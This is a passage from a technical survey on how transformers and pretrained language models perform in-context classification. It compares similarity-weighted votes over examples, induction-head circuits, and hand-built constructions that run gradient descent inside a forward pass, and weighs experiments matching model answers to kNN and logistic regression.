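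In their experiments with 20 examples in 10 dimensions, accuracy approached 100% for k = 1, 3 and 5 on test prompts with clearly separated distances. Models of the same design trained to answer directly for k = 3 or k = 5 did much worse.

Wu and Cao acknowledge that the simplified architecture and artificial data limit what their results say about large models. The impossibility proof also applies only to an exact majority vote in one layer. It doesn't rule out a deeper transformer that retrieves one neighbour per layer, or a softmax vote, in which closer examples count for more. A language model that outputs a label with no intermediate steps could still be using a softmax vote.

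### Votes in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model was not trained to imitate a neighbour rule, so it might not classify like this. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, give a theoretical reason to expect that it does. They assume that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple processes in which a sequence of hidden states produces the words. Under this assumption, the ideal Bayesian prediction from a prompt approaches a similarity-weighted average of the examples' labels as the number of examples grows, apart from an error that depends on how much the task differs from the training text.

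They tested the idea on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads each. The main data set was SST-2, a standard collection of sentences with positive or negative sentiment. For each head, they measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to each example, added it up by label, and compared the label with the highest total to the model's answer. The best head, in layer 17, matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. On five other data sets, the best head for each matched between 63% and 84% of the answers.

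These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The best head's vote was correct on 86.4% of the SST-2 sentences, and Han and colleagues report 89.6% accuracy for GPT-J itself. Two methods with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree about 79% of the time. The best head also looks good partly because it was picked from 448. Han and colleagues did not disable any heads, so the match doesn't show that GPT-J's answers depend on the vote.

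Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, looked for the joining step as well as the vote. They tested four Llama 3 and Falcon models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on six sentence-classification data sets. The prompts had lines like "sentence: … sentiment: positive". In the early layers, the models gather the content of each sentence at the colon before its label. Other heads then copy it from the colon to the label token. To check this, Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors at the colons and applied it to the vectors at the label tokens. It still recognised the class of the sentence, even when they had replaced the label with a wrong one. So a label token's vector contains both the label and features of the sentence, as the vote requires.

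Cho and colleagues found that most induction heads copy labels almost at random, which pulls the answer towards whichever label is most common in the prompt. They counted a head as an induction head if the label tokens received more than five times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly over the prompt. Over half of these heads failed a similar test for the labels that were correct for the query.

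They then blocked particular attention connections in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how much accuracy fell. The model was right 68.6% of the time with four examples and 50.7% with none, so the examples raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points.

| Connection blocked in all layers | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the query's text to its colon | 28.4 |
| From the examples' colons to their labels | 3.4 |
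| From the examples' labels to the query's colon | 10.2 |

Blocking the same number of random connections lowered the score by less than one point in each case. The vote, shown in the third row, accounts for somewhat more than half of what the examples contribute. The effect in the second row is surprisingly small, given that a head would have nothing to compare with the query without features at the label tokens. One possible explanation is that the label tokens also get features directly from the words of the sentence.

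Cho and colleagues describe this circuit as dominant and suggest several other routes that work alongside it. For example, the colon before the third label has already served as a query for the first two examples, and the final colon can copy the result. Blocking the connections between colons reduced performance by at most 1.6 points. The ablations support a large role for the vote in this model but leave a good part of the examples' benefit unexplained.

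A plain vote also cannot explain why language models often change their answers when the examples are rearranged, because a sum is the same in any order. Han and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their account, and Cho and colleagues raise the same objection to kernel regression. But Cho and colleagues also found that the vectors of two sentences are more similar when the sentences are close together in the prompt, so examples near the query get more attention. A softmax vote over these vectors would depend on order too, so the objection applies only to votes whose similarity measure ignores position.

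### What counts as near

In a language model, "near" refers to features that earlier layers have computed, so two film reviews can be neighbours without sharing a word. Each head has its own learned matrix M and scores an example by h_q·M hᵢ, where h_q and hᵢ are the vectors at the query's colon and at the example's label token. M discards most directions in these vectors, so two inputs can be close for one head and far apart for another. When Cho and colleagues used dot products of the full vectors instead, the scores barely favoured the correct labels. The heads whose learned scores did favour them overlapped only partly between data sets.

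Han and colleagues compared several similarity measures on the same task. With similarities from two general-purpose sentence encoders, the vote classified 50% and 52% of the SST-2 sentences correctly, no better than guessing. With the attention of GPT-J's best head as the similarity measure, it reached 79%, against 80.5% for GPT-J itself in this comparison. They conjectured that attention is higher for examples whose predicted next words resemble those predicted for the query when the model reads each text on its own. The correlation was weak, but it tended to be highest in the heads whose votes best matched the model's answers.

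In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) give a clearer picture of the features. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty middle-layer heads write each sentence's class, such as complaint or compliment, into the vector of its label token. These heads attend from the label to the words of the sentence, which fits the explanation for the small loss in Cho and colleagues' second row. At the query, about ninety upper-layer heads match the query's class against the stored classes and copy the labels. Gao and Gao describe these heads as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class".

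Replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the difference in log-probability between the right label and the wrong one by 2.87. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed this difference by only 0.08, so in these models every example of one class is about equally near to the query.

If the features are that coarse and the labels contain no errors, 1-NN, the softmax vote and the prototype rule give the same answers. This may partly explain why the prototype rule fitted the language models best in the comparison by Xiong and colleagues.

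The circuit also has parts that the formula for the vote lacks. The examples' shares in the formula always add up to one, but in these models much of the attention can go to the first position in the prompt, which carries no label. Gao and Gao found that this happens when no label has appeared twice, and that the heads then favour no particular label. About two dozen other heads reduce the models' preference for the most recent label, and disabling them left the models biased towards it.

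This method suits sentences because a model has already learned to tell complaints from compliments, so the examples only have to show which label goes with which class. When the prompt contains random numbers labelled using a hidden weight vector, the model can't have learned the classes in advance, because the rule that decides whether (3, −3.5) belongs with the positive examples is new in every prompt. A model that classifies by comparison can then compare only the coordinates or features computed from them.

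## Fitting weights inside a forward pass, and when this equals a vote of the examples

When the classes aren't known in advance, a transformer could also fit a weight vector to the examples in its prompt and hold it in its activations, where each layer could adjust it slightly. Several groups have shown that this is possible by choosing parameters by hand and proving that a transformer with those parameters carries out a known learning algorithm. Such a hand-built network, called a construction, shows what a transformer can compute, but not whether training would produce that network.

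### Early constructions for regression

Akyürek and colleagues gave two constructions for linear regression. They began with four simple operations on activations: copying numbers from one position to another, multiplying, dividing, and applying a fixed linear formula. Each takes a single transformer layer. Nine of them in a row perform one step of gradient descent on one example. The network computes the prediction w·x, subtracts the label, multiplies the error by x and uses the result to update w. It then copies the new w to the query's position and multiplies it by the query.

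Suppose that w starts at (0, 0), the step size is 0.1, and the only example is A = (2, 1) with label 1. One gradient step on the squared error changes the weights to (0.4, 0.2), which give a prediction of 0.5 for the query q = (3, −3.5). These weights are an actual block of numbers in the activations.

The other construction computes the exact penalised least-squares solution for one example, using a formula for updating a matrix inverse. It must store a d × d matrix at a position, while gradient descent needs to store only a small multiple of d numbers. Both proofs cover a single update, and more updates require more layers. Akyürek and colleagues caution that trained networks "might implement other learning algorithms".

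### Approximate steps for logistic regression

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to a broad family of losses that includes logistic loss. In their construction, every position holds the current weights w next to its own input xᵢ and label. One attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on all the examples together. For each example, it computes w·xᵢ, finds the slope of the loss at that value, and changes w by a multiple of xᵢ proportional to that slope.

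Bai and colleagues replace the softmax in attention with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This kind of attention cannot exactly reproduce the slope of the logistic loss, which is a smooth curve, but each head contributes one bent line, and several heads together approximate the curve. Bai and colleagues prove that for convex losses, the errors from each layer add up and are not amplified by later layers. A final layer then multiplies the weights by the query's input. It needs one head for positive products and another for negative ones, because ReLU would turn a negative product into zero.

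They also built a transformer that first checks whether all the labels in the prompt are 0 or 1. If they are, it performs logistic regression, and if the labels vary continuously, it almost always performs least squares. One set of parameters can therefore contain several learning algorithms.

Their general theorem for gradient descent assumes that the loss has a minimum at a weight vector w of limited length. The logistic loss has no minimum when the examples are separable, which is the most common case in short prompts, so the theorem does not apply there. Adding a small penalty on the length of w would restore a minimum, but the network would then fit a slightly different w.

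### Exact steps with softmax attention

Zhang and Cao's construction uses ordinary softmax attention with only one head per layer, and works for separable examples. It first multiplies each input by its label to get a single vector, zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the inputs are bounded, a feed-forward step can compute this product exactly. A weight vector θ labels example i correctly if θ·zᵢ is positive, so the network no longer needs the labels separately.

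After the examples comes one extra position, with an empty slot for an input and another slot that holds θ. The layer scores each example by −θ·zᵢ, turns the scores into shares with the softmax, and adds the weighted average of the zᵢ to θ:

θ ← θ + η Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ)

This is exactly a gradient step on the exponential loss. The gradient of the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ) is minus the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ)zᵢ. Dividing it by the loss turns the exponentials into coefficients that sum to one, as the softmax does. Zhang and Cao call the procedure normalised gradient descent, and the step size η is a factor in the layer's parameters.

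The formula resembles the softmax vote, in which an example gets a large share if it is similar to the query. Here the shares don't depend on the query, and an example gets a large share if θ labels it wrongly or only just correctly. The table shows the first three layers on the five points A to E from the earlier sections, with η = 1 and θ starting at (0, 0).

| Layer | Share of A and D (each) | Share of B and C (each) | Share of E | θ after the layer | Direction | Label for q |
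|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | (2, 1) | 26.6° | + |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.02 | (3.32, 2.68) | 39.0° | + |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.05 | (4.79, 4.21) | 41.4° | − |

The first layer weights all examples equally. Its θ gives B and C the smallest margins, so the second layer mostly adds those two, which turns θ towards the maximum-margin direction of 45°. The label of q has changed by the third layer. Ordinary gradient descent with the settings used earlier took about 28,000 steps to change the label, and would need about 10²¹ steps to come within 1° of the limit. The normalised version gets that close in twelve layers because dividing by the loss keeps its steps large.

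Zhang and Cao take the general rate from earlier work on normalised gradient descent. For separable examples, the distance between the direction of θ and the maximum-margin direction is at most of order log n/(ηL) after L layers. They estimate that the construction by Bai and colleagues, which imitates ordinary gradient descent, would approach the same direction only at a rate of log log L/log L, so it would need exponentially many layers to get equally close.

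The construction has a side effect that matters when looking for θ in the activations. The layer also adds the weighted average to the empty slots at the examples' positions. Those slots build up a weight vector too, and if θ starts at zero, every position holds the same vector.

### Training a transformer to output weights

Zhang and Cao also asked whether training would find such a layer. They trained a single layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent. The inputs were Gaussian with variance σ², a hidden weight vector determined the labels, and θ started as a random unit vector. The layer's own parameters all started at zero.

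Zhang and Cao prove that gradient descent on these parameters preserves a pattern in which only two numbers change. One multiplies the scores, and the other multiplies the vectors that the layer copies. If the number of examples is at least of order d², the two numbers converge to values close to those in the hand-built layer. Training therefore produces normalised gradient descent, although the target came from ordinary gradient descent. They take this as a sign that transformers are "not merely algorithm imitators".

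A softmax layer always divides by the sum of the exponentials, so it cannot perform the ordinary step exactly. This makes little difference in training, because the random starting direction is unrelated to the labels and so, in high dimensions, the exponential loss is close to exp(σ²/2) for nearly every prompt. Dividing by a constant only changes the step size, and the trained layer compensates by multiplying its step by about that constant. The two algorithms behave differently only when θ already fits the examples, which happens when the layer is applied repeatedly.

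Repeated use is the next stage of the work. The trained layer can run L times in a row, with the same parameters each time. Zhang and Cao call this a looped transformer and prove that, with high probability, the distance between its final direction and the true one is at most of order

log n/(ηL) + d log ρ/n

where ρ is the largest of several quantities, including n and d, and has little effect because only its logarithm counts. The first term measures how far the loop still is from the maximum-margin direction, and the second how far that direction is from the truth. More layers reduce only the first. To bring it down to the size of the second, L has to grow roughly in proportion to n/d, so a longer prompt in the same number of dimensions needs a deeper network to make full use of it.

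The bound holds for a wide class of input distributions centred on zero, not only the Gaussian inputs used in training. In experiments with 500 examples in 20 or 30 dimensions, the looped transformer's weights stayed very close to those of normalised gradient descent on Gaussian, Laplace and uniform inputs. They were also closer to the true direction than the weights of ordinary gradient descent.

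The proof covers the training of one layer, but Zhang and Cao also trained looped transformers of 5, 10 and 20 layers from scratch on prompts with 60 examples in 20 dimensions. This time the target was the true weight vector. Deeper models reached a lower loss, and the parameters of the 20-layer model had the block pattern of the construction.

In all these experiments, the training target is a weight vector and the input contains no query, so a model could succeed only by representing w at its output. An extra layer could multiply θ by a query and return a label, as in the construction by Bai and colleagues, but a network trained only on labels need not compute θ as an intermediate step.

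### Using weights without forming them

A network can give the same answers as a fitted weight vector without representing that vector. The simplest case is one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from w = (0, 0). At that starting point, every example has a predicted probability of one half, so all the examples get equal weight and the step moves w in the direction of Σ yᵢxᵢ. On the five points, Σ yᵢxᵢ is (10, 5), and its dot product with q is 10 × 3 − 5 × 3.5 = 12.5.

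The same number comes out if we multiply each example by q first and add up the results afterwards:

(Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·q = Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

| Example | yᵢxᵢ | yᵢ(xᵢ·q) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | −4 |
| C | (1, 2) | −4 |
| D | (2, 1) | 2.5 |
| E | (4, −1) | 15.5 |
| Sum | (10, 5) | 12.5 |

A network that adds up the middle column has the weight vector (10, 5) in its activations and can use it for any query, while a network that adds up the last column has only five numbers that depend on q, and no weight vector. Both compute the same function, so we can't distinguish them by their answers to any set of prompts.

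The last column is a vote, but its weights are dot products, which can be negative. B has a positive label but lies on the far side of the origin from q, so it counts against the positive class, whereas in a softmax vote every example counts in favour of its own label.

In a language model, the two orders of multiplication also happen at different positions. Earlier positions cannot attend to later ones, so anything computed before the query's position is independent of the query. A model could form (10, 5) at the last label, for instance, but it can only compute the products with q at the query's position or later.

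In linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, fitting weights and taking a vote of the examples may differ only in the order of computation. The layer computes Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), where q is the query, kᵢ is the vector the layer compares with it, and vᵢ is what the layer copies. The computer can multiply each kᵢ by q first, or it can sum the products of vᵢ and kᵢ first and then apply the result to q. Only the second order produces the weights, although the network's parameters and answers are the same either way. Softmax attention rules out the second order because the exponential has to act on each score before the layer adds anything up.

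### Further steps of gradient descent

Later steps do not need w either. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed this for linear regression. In their construction, a layer updates the data "instead of explicitly computing and returning the weights". Each example's position starts with the label and, after every layer, holds the part of the label that the fit has not yet explained. The query's position starts with zero and ends up with minus the prediction. Every layer applies the same rule, in which rᵢ is the number at example i's position:

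rⱼ ← rⱼ − η Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

The query's own number follows this rule too, with q in place of xⱼ. On the five points, with η = 0.05 and the labels treated as plain numbers, two layers give these values:

| | A | B | C | D | E | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.625 |
| After layer 2 | 0.1375 | 0.175 | −0.175 | −0.1375 | 0.0625 | 0.019 |

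The prediction for q is therefore 0.625 after one layer and −0.019 after two. Gradient descent on an explicit weight vector gives the same predictions, with w = (0.5, 0.25) after one step and w = (0.3, 0.2625) after two. Neither vector appears in the network, which stores only the input and one changing number at each position.

Logistic regression works in the same way. Every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each yᵢxᵢ to w, so if w starts at zero, it always has the form

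w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

A network could store only one coefficient αᵢ per example and compute the score of any point x as Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x). If fᵢ is the current score of example i, one step of size η adds η/(1 + exp(yᵢfᵢ)) to αᵢ. With η = 0.1, all five coefficients are 0.05 after one step. After two steps, they are about 0.072 for A and D, 0.077 for B and C, and 0.065 for E. B and C gain most because they have the smallest margins.

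After one gradient step from zero, all the coefficients are equal, so the fit is still a plain vote, in which the relative influence of two examples depends only on how similar each is to the query. From the second step on, the examples still vote, but the network weights each vote by a learned coefficient that depends on the scores of the examples, and therefore on the whole prompt. For example, if we added more points close to B, B's margin would grow and its coefficient would rise more slowly.

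A network that stores the αᵢ blurs the distinction between parametric and non-parametric methods. It needs all the examples for every query, as a non-parametric method does, but it gives the same answers as logistic regression, a standard parametric method.

### The prototype rule as a linear classifier

The prototype rule seems to belong with the methods that compare distances, but it is also a linear classifier. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of the positive and negative examples. Then

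|x − μ₋|² − |x − μ₊|² = 2(μ₊ − μ₋)·x − (|μ₊|² − |μ₋|²)

Both distances contain |x|², so it cancels, leaving a rule with weight vector w = μ₊ − μ₋ and constant term −(|μ₊|² − |μ₋|²)/2. For the five points, μ₊ is (2.33, 0.67) and μ₋ is (−1.5, −1.5). This gives w = (3.83, 2.17), at an angle of 29.5°, and a constant of −0.69. The score for q is 3.2, so the rule labels it +.

If both classes have the same number of examples, Σ yᵢxᵢ equals (n/2)(μ₊ − μ₋). One gradient step from zero then gives weights in the same direction as the prototype rule's, and the two classifiers differ at most in the constant term. With A to D alone, the constant is zero for both. Adding E makes the class sizes unequal, and the directions differ slightly, at 26.6° for the gradient step and 29.5° for the prototype rule.

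Xiong and colleagues found that the prototype rule matched the answers of pretrained language models better than a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. Since the prototype rule is also a linear classifier, their result is evidence against one way of choosing w, but it leaves open whether the models compute w at all. A network can average the dot products xᵢ·q within each class without ever computing μ₊ or μ₋.

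### Kernel gradient descent

The exponential in the softmax vote prevents us from replacing the examples with a weight vector for the original coordinates. A weight vector does exist, however, if we allow more coordinates. For this, the kernel k(x, x′) has to equal an ordinary dot product φ(x)·φ(x′), where the function φ turns each input into a longer list of features. For example, the squared dot product (x·x′)² is a kernel for points in the plane, with the three features

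φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²)

One gradient step from zero on these features gives a positive multiple of Σ yᵢφ(xᵢ). For the five points, this sum is (16, −5.66, 1). A network can get the same answers without computing any features by adding up yᵢk(xᵢ, q). Both calculations give 240.25.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) apply this argument to attention in *Softmax > Linear*. They study classification with several classes and the usual training loss, whereas most earlier constructions were for regression. For linear attention, they obtain the order-of-multiplication identity, by which one layer can perform one gradient step on the raw inputs. Replacing the dot product with a kernel gives one step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a weight vector for the kernel's features. The kernel for softmax attention is exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)). It has infinitely many features, so no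 network could write out all the weights.

Softmax attention differs from this kernel step because it divides by the sum of the exponentials. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the division as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt. On the five points, with β = 0.1 as before, the kernel values times the labels add up to 0.43 for q. The sum of the exponentials is 0.84, so attention returns 0.43/0.84, or about 0.51. The divisor is always positive, so it changes only the confidence and not the predicted label.

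This learning rate is unusual because it depends on the query and is smaller when many examples are close to the query. A method that fits weights would normally have its learning rate set before any query is given. Dragutinović and colleagues note that the dependence has "some of the flavor of non-parametric algorithms". For a single layer, "one step of kernel gradient descent with an adaptive rate" and "a softmax vote" describe the same function, and the softmax vote is the simpler description.

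von Oswald and colleagues also observe that one gradient step in a single layer is the same as a similarity-weighted sum of the labels. They consider that view limited, because it comes from looking at one layer only, while several layers can carry out several steps and reduce the loss further. This is the same difference as the one between equal and learned coefficients αᵢ.

The sharpness β connects the softmax vote to both of the methods that this subject contrasts. Suppose that all inputs have the same length, the scores are dot products and the two classes are equally large. If β is very small, exp(βs) is close to 1 + βs, and the vote is approximately

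ŷ ≈ (β/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·q)

When β is small, the vote is very flat and matches the first gradient step, so it behaves like a linear classifier with w proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ. As β grows, the same layer turns into 1-NN. Whether a softmax head fits weights or compares neighbours may therefore depend only on the value of β.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained single layers with linear or softmax attention on problems where each class covers the region of a sphere closest to a hidden class vector. They report that both kinds of trained layer matched the corresponding gradient steps. Softmax attention did better on the harder problems, which they attribute to both the shape of its kernel and its normalization.

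### From constructions to language models

Sceptics doubt that we can learn much about pretrained language models from such results. The small networks in these experiments are trained only to solve regression or classification problems, whereas a language model is trained to continue text, and its ability to use examples is a by-product. Many prompts also require no fitting. If a user lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's, the model's parameters already contain the answer. The examples only show what sort of answer the user wants, and it is hard to say what loss gradient descent would minimise in that case.

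The sceptics are also wary of linear attention, because a single linear layer can represent so few functions that a network trained to do regression can converge to little besides a gradient step. The match gets worse as the networks become more realistic. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear transformers with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Matching the transformers required a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer and has extra parameters to tune. The agreement was weaker with softmax attention than with linear attention.

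We can rewrite the output of any linear attention layer as a change to a weight matrix, so this identity is not evidence that the layer fits weights. Calling the change a gradient step explains nothing unless the change reduces some loss on the examples.

Von Oswald and colleagues answer part of this criticism, because they compared more than predictions. After they corrected for scale, the trained parameters of a single linear layer matched the hand-built ones, and a network with the average of the two sets performed just as well. They also trained a two-layer network on prompts in which inputs and labels were separate tokens, as in text. Just before the network reached the performance of one gradient step, the output of its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. They interpret this as the first layer learning to join each input to its label, which allowed the second layer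 to do the gradient step. Zhang and Cao's construction removes the reliance on linear attention, since it is exact for the softmax.

Recall from the parameters, as in the capitals example, doesn't explain every prompt either. When a hidden rule labels random numbers, the parameters cannot contain the answer, but the largest Codex model still did better than chance on such prompts. It must have computed those answers from the examples, and the constructions show that a forward pass can carry out a real fitting procedure.

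They do not show that a language model contains one. In their training experiments, Zhang and Cao supply a slot for θ, reuse one layer at every depth and, when they train the whole loop, use the true weights as the target. Training on text provides none of these. If the only target is a label, a network that forms w and one that multiplies each example by the query first will have the same loss, so the training target is no reason to expect a network to form w.

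## What a model's answers can reveal about its method

Logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour rule label some queries differently, and a model's answers to those queries are evidence for one method or the other. Most published comparisons contain few such queries. A model's answers can't show whether it computes the regression weights w as an intermediate step.

### The GPT-3 experiment of 2022

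In the iris test, each of the five shuffles of the data left 75 flowers for testing, so each method gave 375 answers. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 5 each got 359 right, and logistic regression got 361. Any two methods can give a flower different labels only if at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. The two classical methods made 30 mistakes between them, so at most 30 of the 375 answers could show which one GPT-3 resembled. The accuracy figures don't separate those answers from the rest, so they leave the question open.

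In a follow-up, the experimenter rescaled each of the four flower measurements by a different random amount. This could have been a useful test, because rescaling changes which flowers are closest, while an unpenalised logistic regression on overlapping classes adjusts its weights and gives the same answers. But the experimenter again compared only accuracy, which hardly changed.

The nine artificial tasks are more informative. Their points have two coordinates, and the experimenter drew three data sets per task, each with 50 labelled examples and 30 test points. In task 7, the XOR problem, two opposite corners of the plane belong to one class and the other two to the other.

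| Method | XOR task | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5 | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| Logistic regression | 47.8% | 62.3% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 84.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 75.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 76.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (Davinci) | 70.0% | 75.9% |

Davinci answered 63 of 90 test points correctly, or 70%. Guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts, so Davinci was not doing what logistic regression does with the raw coordinates. It could still have used some other straight line. If the four corner groups are equally large, the best line separates one group from the other three. It classifies that group and the two groups of the opposite class correctly, which gives 75% accuracy. Only the smallest model scored clearly above that, and a rule that is right 75% of the time would match its score on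 90 test points about once in forty attempts.

We also learn little from the XOR result about whether the model uses logistic regression on features it computes itself. If both coordinates are measured from the centre, their product x₁x₂ is positive in two opposite corners and negative in the other two. A network that computes this product in an early layer needs only one weight to solve the task.

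The experimenter also replaced every digit with a fixed random letter, so identical numbers still looked identical. Davinci's score on the XOR task fell to 47.8%. The model had evidently been using the size of the numbers, not just matching pieces of text.

In some informal tests, GPT-3 had to predict a number instead of a label. One prompt contained noisy points from the line y = 24x + 95 with x between 30 and 70, and GPT-3 followed the line reasonably well outside that range, though less well farther out. Averaging the examples' outputs can't do this, because an average never exceeds the largest output in the prompt. Two other tests used curved functions, and on one of them GPT-3 failed outside the range of the examples. Classification can't provide this kind of evidence, because a vote among examples and a fitted rule both return one of the same two labels.

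### Agreement on ordinary text

Narnoli and Surdeanu compared individual answers as well as accuracy. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six data sets with about 900 to 1,700 test texts each. Two of the sets were for classifying news by topic, two for classifying sentiment, one for detecting machine-written text and one for detecting offensive text. For every query, a separate sentence encoder retrieved the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training texts, and all the methods received the same ones.

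Their measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot on the set of offensive texts. With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini and kNN gave the same label about 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 because both labelled almost every text "offensive".

Narnoli and Surdeanu report that the language models were slightly closer to kNN than to logistic regression. The table averages the kappas over the six data sets, with 50 queries from each.

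| Model | Examples | Kappa with kNN | Kappa with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-7B | 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-7B | 20 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Changing one answer in 50 moves kappa by at least about 0.02, so these leads depend on a handful of answers. Logistic regression is ahead for Llama with 20 examples, and for all three models on one of the sentiment sets with both 10 and 20 examples.

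A bigger problem is that kNN's answer here is just the most common label in the prompt, because the prompt contains exactly the k retrieved texts and kNN takes a majority vote over all of them. The sentence encoder had already compared the query with the examples. A language model that ignored the query and counted labels would agree with this kNN perfectly without doing any nearest-neighbour search. Narnoli and Surdeanu also tried a version that gives more similar texts more weight. Its accuracy was nearly the same, and they report the kappas only for the plain vote.

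Logistic regression was at a disadvantage because it worked from word frequencies in the examples, whereas kNN benefited from the encoder's much richer features through the retrieval. A difference between their scores may therefore reflect the features rather than the method. With a single example, logistic regression has nothing to fit, so the experiment used 1-NN instead, which makes the kNN and logistic regression columns identical in that case.

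GPT-4o-mini and kNN also had little chance to disagree on many prompts, because all the labels in the prompt were the same. On the four-topic news set with ten examples, this was true for 49% of queries, and GPT-4o-mini matched kNN on 99% of those. They matched on 82% of the remaining queries. That is still high, but kNN and GPT-4o-mini were both right on almost nine tenths of this data set, so they had to agree often.

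The paper's main claim is that language models behave like these classifiers when the examples are relevant to the query. Across data sets, relevance as judged by a human annotator correlated with the agreement (kappa) between GPT-4o-mini and kNN at 0.56 for one example, 0.73 for ten and 0.80 for twenty. Each correlation comes from only six points, one per data set. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. Narnoli and Surdeanu note that they have not shown that relevance causes the agreement, and they propose an experiment that would vary relevance while holding the model and data set fixed.

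Some of the models' answers clearly came from neither kNN nor logistic regression. On film-review sentences with ten examples, kNN was right 72% of the time and logistic regression 73%, while the three language models scored between 90% and 93% because they could already recognise a favourable review. With ten poor examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini often gave the same answers as it did with no examples. Agreement between the two sets of answers (kappa) was 0.98 on the ten-topic news set, but only 0.13 on one sentiment set.

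### Labels that a model cannot know in advance

Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the classes. They ran each sentence through the model, recorded its vector at one layer, and chose a direction in the space of those vectors. They labelled a sentence 1 if its vector lay on the positive side of that direction and 0 otherwise. A correct weight vector therefore existed in the model's own features, but the label usually had no meaning readers would recognise. The prompts contained up to 500 labelled sentences. They repeated each prompt with all the labels swapped, so that a fixed preference for one label could not raise the score.

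The eight models learned well when the sentences varied a lot along the chosen direction, and poorly when they hardly varied along it. Distance-based rules would produce this pattern, because a direction with little variation barely affects which example or class average is closest. Fitted weights could also produce it. The vectors had more entries than there were examples, and in that case the shortest weight vector that fits the examples also favours directions with a lot of variation.

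To identify the method, Xiong and colleagues fitted six simple learners to the models' answers. These were the prototype rule, 1-NN, gradient descent, a softmax vote, a Bayesian version of the prototype rule, and a Kalman filter, which keeps a running least-squares fit. Each learner processed the sentences in order and predicted the model's next answer. The prototype rule predicted the answers best across the eight models and, for one of them, across five data sets.

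The gradient-descent learner made only one update per example. None of the six learners fitted a logistic regression to all the examples until it converged, so the experiment did not test that method.

The learners also started from the model's final-layer vectors. By then the model had read the earlier labels, and Xiong and colleagues found that successful learning made the two classes easier to separate in these vectors. If earlier layers have already separated the classes, a simple rule will predict the model's answers well, whatever method those layers used. The result still shows that the models leave some information unused, because some of the linear learners classified the sentences more accurately than the language model did from the same vectors.

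### Networks trained on known tasks

Researchers who train a transformer from scratch on artificial tasks know how the labels were generated and can test the transformer where the candidate methods differ most. Garg and others did this in 2022 for linear regression and found that the transformer's predictions were about as accurate as those of least squares. Akyürek and colleagues then compared the predictions one by one. Their main model had 16 layers and was given up to 40 examples with eight numbers each.

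The transformer's predictions were very close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples, with an average squared difference below 0.01 after scaling for dimension. Averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples gave a much worse match, as did taking a single step of gradient descent. The most informative prompts had fewer than eight examples, so infinitely many weight vectors fit each one exactly. On these prompts, the transformer's predictions matched those of the shortest such vector.

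This precision was possible because the answers were numbers. Akyürek and colleagues could query the network many times, fit a linear function to its answers, and compare the resulting "implicit" weights with those of textbook methods. These weights describe the network's answers, not its activations. The regression network that stores one changing number per example would also yield good implicit weights, even though it never forms a weight vector.

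The best-matching method also depended on label noise and network depth. When the labels contained noise, the network behaved like a penalised fit with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Those with two to four layers resembled a penalised fit, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. A finding about one network therefore can't be transferred to another of a different depth, let alone to a language model.

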